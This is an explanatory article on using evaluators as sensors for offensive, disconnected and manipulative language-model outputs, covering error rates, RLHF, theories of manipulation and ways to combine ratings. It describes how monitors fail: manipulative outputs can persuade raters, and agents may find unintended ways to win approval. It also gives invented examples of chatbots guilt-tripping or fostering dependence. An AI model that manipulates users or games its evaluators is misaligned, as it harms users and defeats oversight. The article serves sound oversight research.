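# Human evaluators as sensors for offensive, disconnected and manipulative AI outputs

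## What does it mean to use evaluators as sensors for AI outputs?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting what should come next, which does not guarantee that the output is fit to show to anyone. Developers therefore rely on people and separate programs to examine outputs and report faults. An output may be offensive, disconnected or manipulative. A disconnected output does not fit the conversation, the facts or the user's evident situation. A manipulative output is, roughly, one that influences people by bypassing their reasoning. An evaluator is a person or program outside the model that judges whether an output has such a fault, and a flag is the evaluator's report that it does.

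In control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, a sensor is the part of a system that supplies reports of this kind. The comparison describes a role that a contractor reading transcripts can fill, as can a user who presses a thumbs-down button or a program that scans for slurs. It is useful because engineers have long had ways to state how good a sensor is and to work out how a bad one affects the system that depends on it.

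### From the thermostat to the language model

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares a thermometer's reading with 20 and switches on the heating if the room is too cold. The heating warms the room, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a feedback loop. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper on AI in machines that act on the physical world, notes that feedback is most valuable when the engineer's model of the system is incomplete. The thermostat works without any theory of draughts or insulation. The same approach suits language models, because nobody can reliably use a model's billions of internal numbers to predict what it will write, but a reader can check the output.

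| Part of the loop | Thermostat | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under control | The room | The language model |
| What the sensor measures | Air temperature | The model's output |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The evaluator |
| Target | 20 degrees | A standard, such as a written guideline on offensive text |
| Error signal | Degrees below the target | The flag |
| Correction | The heating comes on | Blocking or rewriting the output, or retraining the model |

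The sensor analogy is slightly inexact. A thermometer only measures temperature, and another part of the system compares the reading with the target. An evaluator usually reads the output and compares it with the standard in a single judgement.

Several recent papers make a similar mapping, each with a different sensor. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats a language model's correction of its own answers as a control loop, in which the sensor is an automatic error detector that works without an answer key. The detector reports the type of error, its severity and its location in the text, which is far more information than a thumbs-down provides, and a controller uses this to write a prompt that asks for a specific repair. The paper also identifies a counterpart to overshoot, which occurs when a thermostat heats a room past its target. In the model's case, a correction damages content that was already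 right. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes controllers outside the model that monitor its outputs and send back corrective signals. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, applies the loop to a much larger system that includes the model and the people and institutions that use it, with a governing body as the supervisory controller.

The position paper *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) expresses the idea in equations. A safety score for the model's output equals a weighted sum of the model's internal parameters plus random noise, and the aim is to keep the score near a target, such as a toxicity score no higher than some threshold. Perrier presents this as a toy model, and real language models are far more complex. But even equations this simple show how a faulty sensor affects a feedback loop that otherwise works well, which matters for evaluators.

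In the standard linear treatment, the quantity under control is

y = T·r + S·d − T·n

where r is the target, d is an outside disturbance such as an open window, and n is the sensor's error. The factors S and T depend on the loop gain L, which measures how strongly the loop reacts to an error: S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L), so they always add up to 1. Take a gain of 9, which makes S 0.1 and T 0.9. An open window that would have cooled the room by 5 degrees now cools it by half a degree. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high, though, leaves the room 1.8 degrees colder than an accurate one would. Raising the gain suppresses the window's effect further and lets even more of the thermometer's error through. As *Physical AI* puts the general point, a strong loop shrinks disturbances but transmits measurement noise. If the analogy holds for AI, a developer who corrects a model harder on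 the strength of evaluators' flags will also build the evaluators' mistakes into it more faithfully.

The same paper also points out that overly long delays in sensing or computation can destabilise a loop even when the correction is in the right direction. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it has almost no delay. If a complaint affects the model only at its next retraining, the model or the way people use it may have changed by then.

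### Who the evaluators are

Crowd raters are people whom a developer or contractor pays to judge outputs against written guidelines. They can judge many outputs, but most have no special knowledge of the subject. Experts such as doctors or lawyers can recognise a wrong dosage or an invented precedent that a crowd rater would miss, but there are fewer of them and their time costs more. Unlike either group, users know what they were trying to achieve and what state they were in when they asked, but they report only what they notice and can be bothered to report. An ethics module is a separate automated component that checks outputs against moral or safety rules. It may be a short list of forbidden terms or another language model, and it can check every output.

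These evaluators do not all give the same kind of feedback. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) lists selections, rankings and ratings among the forms that human feedback takes before developers use it to update a model. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), people find it hard to give each output a calibrated and consistent score. Choosing the better of two outputs is easier, which is partly why feedback takes different forms.

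Developers can also combine evaluators. Basir describes a gate that releases an output when a measure of uncertainty stays below a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a human reviewer or falls back on a safe response. The gate becomes part of the sensor, because no person reviews a manipulative output whose measured uncertainty is below the threshold.

"External" here means outside the model, so it includes raters the developer employs and filters running on the developer's own servers. "Evaluator" took on a narrower public meaning in September 2026, when Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, committed the company to hosting outside inspectors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company give "employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and help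 assess how companies train their models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Embedded evaluators do a different job from raters. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can assess how a company operates and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now work with Anthropic's systems as embedded evaluators, but Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data. They therefore cannot read users' conversations to flag bad replies.

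The work of outside assessors is closer to testing a sensor than to acting as one. OpenAI named its first four assessors in November, and one of them, Apollo Research, will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It will also judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers' intentions. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages.

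### How to tell a good evaluator from a bad one

An evaluator can make two kinds of error, passing a faulty output or flagging a sound one, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish them. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator flags. The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator passes, or one minus sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the evaluator flags. The base rate, which is the share of all outputs that have the fault, does not affect these three measures, but it has a large effect on precision, the share of flagged outputs that are faulty.

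Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, 0.5% of them manipulative, and an evaluator with 70% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate reviews them all.

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 4,975 | 5,325 |
| Passed | 150 | 94,525 | 94,675 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The evaluator catches 350 manipulative outputs and misses 150. It also raises 4,975 false alarms, because 5% of a very large number of innocent outputs is still a large number. Of the 5,325 flags, fewer than 7% are right. In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false alarm rate f,

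precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

When faults are rare, lowering the false alarm rate improves precision much more than raising sensitivity does. An evaluator that caught all 500 manipulative outputs, with the same 5% false alarm rate, would still be right in only about 9% of its flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise precision to 41%, even with sensitivity still at 70%.

The same arithmetic can make a laboratory test misleading. If half the outputs in a test set are manipulative, 93% of the same evaluator's flags will be right, even though the evaluator hasn't improved. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is also misleading. In the original example, the evaluator scores 94.9%, while one that passed everything without reading it would score 99.5%.

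An evaluator with low precision can still be useful. Manipulation falls from 0.5% of all outputs to about 0.16% of those it passes, and the rate among those it flags is thirteen times the original, so the flagged outputs are worth reviewing again. If a second evaluator with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, checks the 5,325 flags, about 245 correct flags and 249 false ones remain. Precision rises to roughly 50%, but the pair catches only 49% of the manipulative outputs because either evaluator can miss one. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If the first evaluator's flags triggered automatic blocking, users would lose one in twenty sound answers.

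Evaluators' average sensitivity can hide large differences between groups of outputs. Basir proposes limits on how much the miss rate (false-negative rate) may differ between groups of people in systems for hospital triage and lending. The same check makes sense for evaluators. If two thirds of the manipulative outputs are in English, evaluators who catch 90% of those and only 30% in every other language still catch 70% overall.

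### Evaluators who train the model

Much human judgement enters a model before any user sees it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the method into two parts. First, raters choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Then the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning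 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model replaces the reward that ordinary reinforcement learning gets from the environment, such as points in a game. A common version of RLHF also penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

Developers thus calibrate the reward model against human raters, then use it to score far more answers than the raters could ever read. Any error it learned from the raters, or introduced itself, affects all of its scores. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) concludes that the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how well the finished system can match human intentions, and that work on the reward model should be more productive than the same effort spent on making the language model bigger. The first claim follows fairly directly from the structure of the feedback loop, but the second is an uncertain prediction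 about research priorities.

Unlike flags, comparisons also don't record whether either answer is manipulative. When both are, the rater still has to pick one, and the reward model learns to give it the higher score.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Raters get tired, and late in a shift they may pass an output they would have flagged that morning. A person's sensitivity is therefore closer to an average over good and bad hours than to the fixed tolerance printed on an instrument.

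Human evaluators can also be persuaded, which is a more serious problem for treating them as sensors. Perrier's equations give the noise the same spread whatever state the model is in, a common simplification for instruments. Adding sensors reduces errors of that kind. For example, if three raters each miss 30% of manipulative outputs, independently of one another, all three will miss the same output only 2.7% of the time. But manipulative outputs can work on evaluators too. An output that convinces one rater it is harmless has a fair chance of convincing the next, in which case their errors are correlated and extra raters help much less than the calculation suggests.

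Slower changes are harder to see. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, draws on second-order cybernetics, which studies observers as parts of the systems they observe. It argues that nobody is outside the system, because people and AI adapt to each other. Basir likewise lists shifts in users' trust, reliance and susceptibility to manipulation among the effects a monitoring system should track. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year may judge its tone by what they have become used to.

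Unlike thermometers, evaluators have to interpret what they are measuring. Twenty degrees is the same temperature for every thermometer, and a laboratory can check a doubtful instrument against a better one. An evaluator has to decide what counts as manipulative before judging whether an output qualifies, and two careful raters who define it differently are measuring different things. This also affects the earlier calculations, because calculating sensitivity, precision and the other measures requires knowing which outputs are faulty. The invented example assumed 500 manipulative outputs. With a real model, more evaluators would have to find and count them, and they would need a definition to work from.

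## What counts as offensive, disconnected or manipulative?

A usable definition specifies what raters should look for in an output and what else they need to know before deciding. Plain working definitions are enough for offensive and disconnected outputs, but philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation and still disagree.

### Offensive outputs

An insult demeans a particular person, while criticism addresses something they did. "Your second paragraph repeats the first" is criticism, but "only an idiot would make this point twice" is an insult. Context can change the judgement. A rater who sees only the reply may wrongly flag "this could put an insomniac to sleep" when the user had asked the chatbot to mock their poem.

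Hateful content demeans people, or urges others to harm or exclude them, because of their ethnicity, religion, disability or a similar characteristic. It can be politely worded, as in "I wouldn't let the flat to immigrants, as they don't look after property." "The pamphlet called immigrants vermin, which made attacks on them easier to excuse" isn't hateful, because it reports the slur without endorsing it. Raters therefore have to judge what an output endorses, which can't be done by checking it against a list of forbidden words.

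Some outputs offend certain readers without demeaning anyone. A comic sketch about a drunken saint, for example, may upset devout readers and amuse others. A rater's own reaction is poor evidence of whether such an output is offensive, since it may mostly reflect which group the rater belongs to. The guideline therefore has to specify an audience, and the rater has to judge whether a substantial share of that audience would take offence. The same sketch could be acceptable on a comedy site but not in a school's homework helper. Someone also has to decide how large a share is substantial, because raters can't determine that by reading the output carefully.

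### Disconnected outputs

An output is incoherent if its parts don't fit together. The contradiction can be within one sentence, as in "The museum is closed on Mondays, so go on Monday to see the paintings", or it can span several messages. For example, a chatbot might say a train journey takes two hours in its third reply and five hours in its ninth, though each reply would seem coherent by itself.

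An irrelevant output makes sense but doesn't help with what the user asked. For example, a history of weaving doesn't help someone get red wine out of a wool carpet. Material the user didn't request can still be relevant. If a user asks which ladder to buy for cleaning gutters, a one-line warning about power lines is relevant because it helps them do the job safely.

An ungrounded output states something as fact without adequate support. "The pharmacy on Mill Street is open until nine" is ungrounded if the chatbot had no access to the opening hours, even if the statement is right. When the model works from a document, the rater has to check that document too, because a summary that reports a 12% rise in profit can seem fine even when the original reports a 12% rise in revenue. Guidelines should also specify what raters check against, since a faithful summary of a mistaken document is grounded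 in that document but factually wrong.

An output can also misread the user's emotional state. For example, a user writes "Brilliant, it's deleted the whole folder", and the chatbot replies "Glad that worked!" A harder case is a user whose dog died this morning and who asks whether they still have to pay for tomorrow's vet appointment. Opening with "Great question!" is plainly wrong, and four paragraphs of condolence that never mention the fee arguably misread the user too. A correct answer with one kind sentence would probably pass, although some people would want no sympathy from a machine. The rater can judge only the emotional state evident in the user's messages, so the model hasn't misread a user who hides their distress completely.

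### Manipulation and other ways of influencing people

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which uses evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts. They treat deception, which instils false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They exclude coercion from persuasion because it relies on incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of injury. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forcing anyone to choose a particular option.

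Suppose a travel company sets up a chatbot to sell insurance to its customers.

| Form of influence | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Writes "You've booked a ski trip, and your current policy excludes skiing", which is true |
| Deception | Writes "Austrian law requires every visitor to buy this policy", which is false |
| Manipulation without a false claim | Writes "Imagine telling your children you did it to save eleven euros" |
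| Coercion | Writes "Buy it now or we cancel your flight home" |
| Nudge | Ticks the insurance box in advance, with a clear note that the customer can untick it |

Real outputs often mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. A rater who judges such a message as a whole may excuse the shaming because the evidence is good.

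Nudges are the hardest to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges argue that a surgeon has to present the figures in some way, so choosing the more encouraging way isn't manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a deliberate nudge can be manipulative. Philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The question matters for chatbots because they have to choose an order for every list they write.

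### Three accounts of manipulation

In a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

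Whether influence counts as manipulation depends partly on whose standards are used. Noggle originally judged the mental state an influencer tries to produce by the influencer's own standards, so a person who spreads a panic they sincerely share isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers ask whether the mental state is actually faulty. Raters will need something closer to the second approach, because they can check whether a fear fits the facts but not whether a language model regards it as excessive.

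Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may leave the parent with no false belief or misplaced emotion. In the book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle answers that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. On this newer account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing either sort of mistake. According to the encyclopedia, it is an open question whether manipulative pressure works that way.

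Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead treat concealment as central to manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Once people know that somebody is influencing them, they can take that into account when they decide.

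The obvious objection is that some manipulation is done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation. They would say that her father coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she just acted on a bad reason.

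Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman's patter stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulated anyone then depends on how alert the customer was, which seems to misplace the responsibility. The definition could also cover attempts at hidden influence, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation, strictly speaking, succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also makes rating harder, because a rater who spots a trick has shown only that an attentive person looking for tricks can spot it. The rater still has to estimate whether a user who came for advice would.

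By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it told the person nothing about why they should comply. Klenk first called this influence "careless" but now calls it indifferent, because "careless" suggested laziness (*Rethinking Manipulation*). The definition includes parents who get small children to behave by whatever means work, and Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. Raters who applied the definition literally would flag many harmless outputs.

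It is unclear how far a language model can aim at anything. Klenk allows that software might itself manipulate or might be a tool used by people who manipulate. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* instead focuses on influence that is not accidental, whether or not it is intentional. If a company keeps whichever wording sells most, the wording's effect on customers is not accidental, even if nobody at the company has considered how the wording works.

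Here is how the three accounts apply to four invented cases.

| Case | Noggle: faulty mental state | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | Klenk: indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel chatbot writes "only two rooms left" when forty are free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A companion chatbot writes "I'm trying to make you feel guilty so you'll stay" to a user who knows it has no feelings but feels guilty anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
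| A health app secretly steers users towards drinking less by raising true facts about alcohol when they are hungover and easiest to worry, so that they see the reasons to cut down | No | Yes | No |
| A charity's chatbot openly asks for money and gives true, relevant facts about a famine, which the charity chose only because they raised the most in tests | No | No | Yes |

The charity case is particularly difficult because a rater cannot tell from the message alone whether it is manipulative. Another charity might send the same message because it wanted donors to understand the famine, and on Klenk's account that would not be manipulation.

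Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, so cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied work should often identify the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. This is probably the most useful advice in the debate for raters, because a flag that records "false scarcity" or "misplaced guilt" is informative even if the developer and the rater prefer different theories.

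### A working definition for raters

El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative AI output by three conditions. It is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It is also likely to undermine users' ability to decide for themselves or to decide well. Because the definition depends on likely effects, a rater doesn't have to establish what anyone intended or whether the output convinced the user.

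Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot to compare two contracts, and it replies "I've studied every plan on the market, and nobody sensible picks the basic one". If it hasn't studied them, the reply meets all three conditions, because it uses fake expertise and social pressure instead of comparing the contracts.

"Most customers your age choose the premium plan" is borderline manipulative even when it is true. It appeals to people's tendency to copy others, but the choices of similar customers can also be real evidence. A rater could reasonably pass it if the chatbot also explains what each plan includes, and flag it if this is the only reason the chatbot gives for paying more.

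An output can frighten the user without being manipulative. "Get that lump checked this week. Most are harmless, but the others are easier to treat early" may cause fear, but it should pass because the fear fits the facts. Similarly, the encyclopedia says that graphic warnings about the dangers of smoking don't seem obviously manipulative, even when they contain no new information.

El-Sayed and colleagues also list features of AI models that can contribute to persuasion. Some are warning signs, such as threats, false authority and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement. Others, such as politeness and adapting to a user's preferences, are harmless in most conversations. The list can help raters notice where an output might be influencing the user, but raters who treated every item as a fault would flag outputs just for being polite.

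Raters can also misjudge a message when they see it alone. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a long exchange allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone. If the chatbot had a hidden incentive to make the user dependent, it might offer to be "the one place you come to" and mention how introverted the user is. A rater who saw only that reply could take it for warmth. A rater who had also seen a month of replies discouraging the user from phoning friends would read it very differently, but still wouldn't see the incentive.

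Shen and colleagues also separate whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. To judge whether it is wrong, they consider who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the resulting action and whether one side has much more power. A guideline could do the same by asking raters to flag the influence first and then judge its severity.

### Process harm and outcome harm

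El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's autonomy or ability to reason. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Falsely telling a customer that a hotel has "only two rooms left" causes process harm even if the customer books in a hurry and loves the hotel. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, for instance if sound diet advice inadvertently leads to an eating disorder.

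El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because people agree more readily that it is harmful, whereas outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight. Process harm is also easier for raters to judge, because a transcript contains at least part of the process but usually not what the user did next.

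But the outputs that look most manipulative to raters don't necessarily have the largest effects. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They used the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Cue frequency did not consistently predict how well the model changed people's minds.

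Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, mainly on the basis of their outcomes. A 2023 draft, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covers AI systems that use a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must also take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues confirm that the Act as adopted requires actual or likely significant harm. It doesn't require an intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which describes the provision as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice. On that reading, an open guilt trip might escape the ban.

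Suppose instead that a companion chatbot says, without admitting its purpose, that it will be lonely if the user leaves. If the user stays online for ten more minutes, there is process harm, but the case would almost certainly fall below the legal threshold. If the same sentence keeps someone in a mental health crisis from calling a doctor, the harm could be significant. Akbulut and colleagues studied effects below the threshold, partly because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical and partly because small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society.

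### What a rater can see

The table separates what a rater can find in one message from what the rest of the conversation adds, and lists the facts that may appear in neither.

| Fault | In one message | In the whole conversation | Outside the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Usually visible | Whether the user asked for it | Little that matters |
| Hateful content | Usually visible | Whether the model is quoting or endorsing it | Little that matters |
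| Content that offends only some groups | The material that might offend | Clues about the audience | Effect: how that audience reacts |
| Incoherence | Contradictions within the message | Contradictions between messages | Nothing |
| Irrelevance | Rarely visible | What the user asked for | Any purpose that the user didn't mention |
| Factual ungroundedness | The claim, but often not its support | Any documents that the user supplied | Facts that the rater has to look up |
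| Misreading of the user's emotional state | Rarely visible | The state that the user's messages make evident | Feelings that the user kept private |
| Manipulation as a faulty mental state | Some misplaced guilt or fear, and false claims that the rater can check | Pressure that builds up slowly | Effect: what the user came to believe or feel; on Noggle's 1996 version, also intent |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | Rarely visible | Repeated steering towards the same choice | Intent: undisclosed goals; effect: whether the user noticed |
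| Manipulation as indifference to reasons | Rarely visible | Whether the model ever offers reasons | Intent: why the developer or model used that method |
| Outcome harm, including the Article 5 test | Not visible | Only what the user reports | Effect: what the user did and what harm followed |

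## How does an evaluator's flag change what the system does?

A customer asks a language-learning app's chatbot how to cancel her subscription, and it replies, "Almost nobody who stops now ever starts again, and your tutor will be so disappointed." The company has no figures on how many people return, and the tutor is a cartoon character that can't be disappointed. A careful rater should flag the reply as manipulative, but the flag does nothing by itself. The developer has to select the reply for review, ask raters a question that lets them report the fault, combine answers that may disagree, and use the result in a process that changes what the chatbot writes.

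### Choosing which outputs to review

People can read only a small share of a chatbot's outputs, and the simplest way to choose that share is at random. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes an early proposal of this kind by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The system carries out most actions on its own but occasionally sends a description of one to a human operator, who scores it. Training uses only the scored actions, but as long as the system can't tell which actions the operator will review, it learns to choose each one as if it were going to be reviewed.

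A more detailed version adds a second learning system as a critic. 99% of actions go ahead unexamined, and the critic decides whether to challenge each of the remaining 1%. The operator reviews only the challenged actions, scoring both the action and the challenge at +1 or −1, so the critic learns not to raise pointless objections. The operator can also use additional AI assistants to look for problems. Christiano acknowledged that more sophisticated systems might still find unintended ways to get the operator's approval.

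Random review shows how common a fault is, but it finds few examples of a rare one. The earlier model produced 500 manipulative outputs in 100,000. A 1% sample would contain about five of the manipulative ones, and an evaluator with 70% sensitivity would flag three or four, far too few to retrain a model on.

Developers can find more examples by letting users or a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, pick the outputs that raters read. A classifier that catches 70% of manipulative outputs would send raters 350 of the 500, but they would never see the other 150. The developer can partly fix this by also sending raters a random 1% of the outputs that the classifier did not select, and counting each fault found there as 100. This sample would probably include only one or two of the 150, so the estimate of how many the classifier missed would be very rough, but it would reveal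 a classifier that was missing thousands.

Testers can also provoke faults deliberately, a practice known as red-teaming. Crowd workers held 8,000 conversations with Google's chatbot model LaMDA to produce replies for safety rating (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). They chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics or tried to make the model break its safety rules. DeepMind, Google's sister AI laboratory, gave its testers narrower instructions. Each tester received one rule and tried to get the chatbot Sparrow to break it (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

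Both models are long out of date, but developers still collect outputs in similar ways. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. A test like this can show which model handles hard cases better, but not how often an ordinary user encounters a fault, because it leaves out most ordinary conversations.

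### Putting the question to raters

LaMDA's raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether a reply violated each safety objective. For quality, they judged whether a reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. If someone says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it could follow almost any expression of enthusiasm. A reply that wasn't sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, so raters didn't have to judge it on those qualities.

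Glaese and colleagues divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters used a five-point scale, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", to judge whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The researchers then merged the two "break" answers and the two "follow" answers, and discarded "unsure". This gave them clean labels for training, but it also removed some of the examples most useful for training a classifier, because raters are most likely to be unsure about borderline cases.

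Separate rules make a flag more informative, but only if one of them fits the fault. None of Sparrow's 23 rules mentions manipulation. A rater could have flagged the parrot reply under the rule against implausible statements or the one against general harm. Neither flag would record that the reply made the customer feel guilty for no good reason, so a classifier trained on those flags might learn to detect invented statistics but miss attempts to make customers feel guilty.

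Sparrow's raters also did a separate task, in which they read several possible replies and picked the best.

### Combining the raters' answers

LaMDA's developers used majority voting. A reply counted as sensible if at least three of five raters said "yes", and as safe if at least two of three said "no" when asked whether it violated each safety objective. A "maybe" therefore counted against the reply in both cases, which is a reasonable default when passing a bad reply is worse than losing a good one.

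Voting works well when raters are equally good and make their mistakes independently. If three raters each have 70% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, their majority vote has 78% sensitivity and a 0.7% false alarm rate. If 0.5% of outputs are faulty, precision rises from under 7% for one rater to about 35% for the majority. But when each rater catches fewer than half of the faults, the majority catches even fewer. If three raters each have 40% sensitivity, their majority vote has 35%.

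A majority also gives a careless rater the same influence as a careful one. Suppose one rater has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, while two others have 60% sensitivity and a 40% false alarm rate. The good rater flags an output and the other two pass it. To find the probability of a fault, work out how likely these three answers would be for a faulty output and for a sound one:

faulty: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

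sound: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The answers are four times as likely if the output is faulty. With a base rate of 5%, the probability of a fault is

0.05 × 0.144 / (0.05 × 0.144 + 0.95 × 0.036) ≈ 17%

So the output is still probably sound, as the majority said, but it is more than three times as likely to be faulty as an average output. If the two weak raters flag an output and the good one passes it, the probability that it is faulty falls to 1.3%. A developer who sent only the outputs flagged by a majority for a second review would review the safer output and release the riskier one.

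This calculation requires each rater's error rates, which the developer usually doesn't know. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the ratings alone. Their method starts with a guess about which outputs are faulty, such as the majority vote, and from it estimates the base rate and each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is faulty, as in the example above, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

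*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas. For yes-or-no flags, a rater's estimated sensitivity is the sum of the fault probabilities of the outputs they flagged, divided by the sum for all the outputs they read. If a rater reads four outputs with fault probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and flags those at 0.9 and 0.3, their sensitivity is 1.2/2.0, or 60%. The same calculation with the probabilities that the outputs are sound (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8) gives a false alarm rate of 0.8/2.0, or 40%.

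The Dawid-Skene method never checks the ratings against the truth. It assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models used as raters violate this assumption when they share training data. People who fall for the same trick violate it too. If two of three raters are usually charmed by replies that use guilt trips, the method may treat their agreement as evidence that the replies are sound. The third rater, who keeps flagging these replies, then appears to raise false alarms and loses influence despite being the only one to catch the fault.

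Even a few outputs with known answers can help estimate evaluators' error rates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled videos for testing AI models, fixed the answers for a trusted subset and used each annotator's performance on it to set their initial error rates. It also treated its in-house experts as reliable from the start. To do the same for manipulation, someone would still have to decide the trusted answers.

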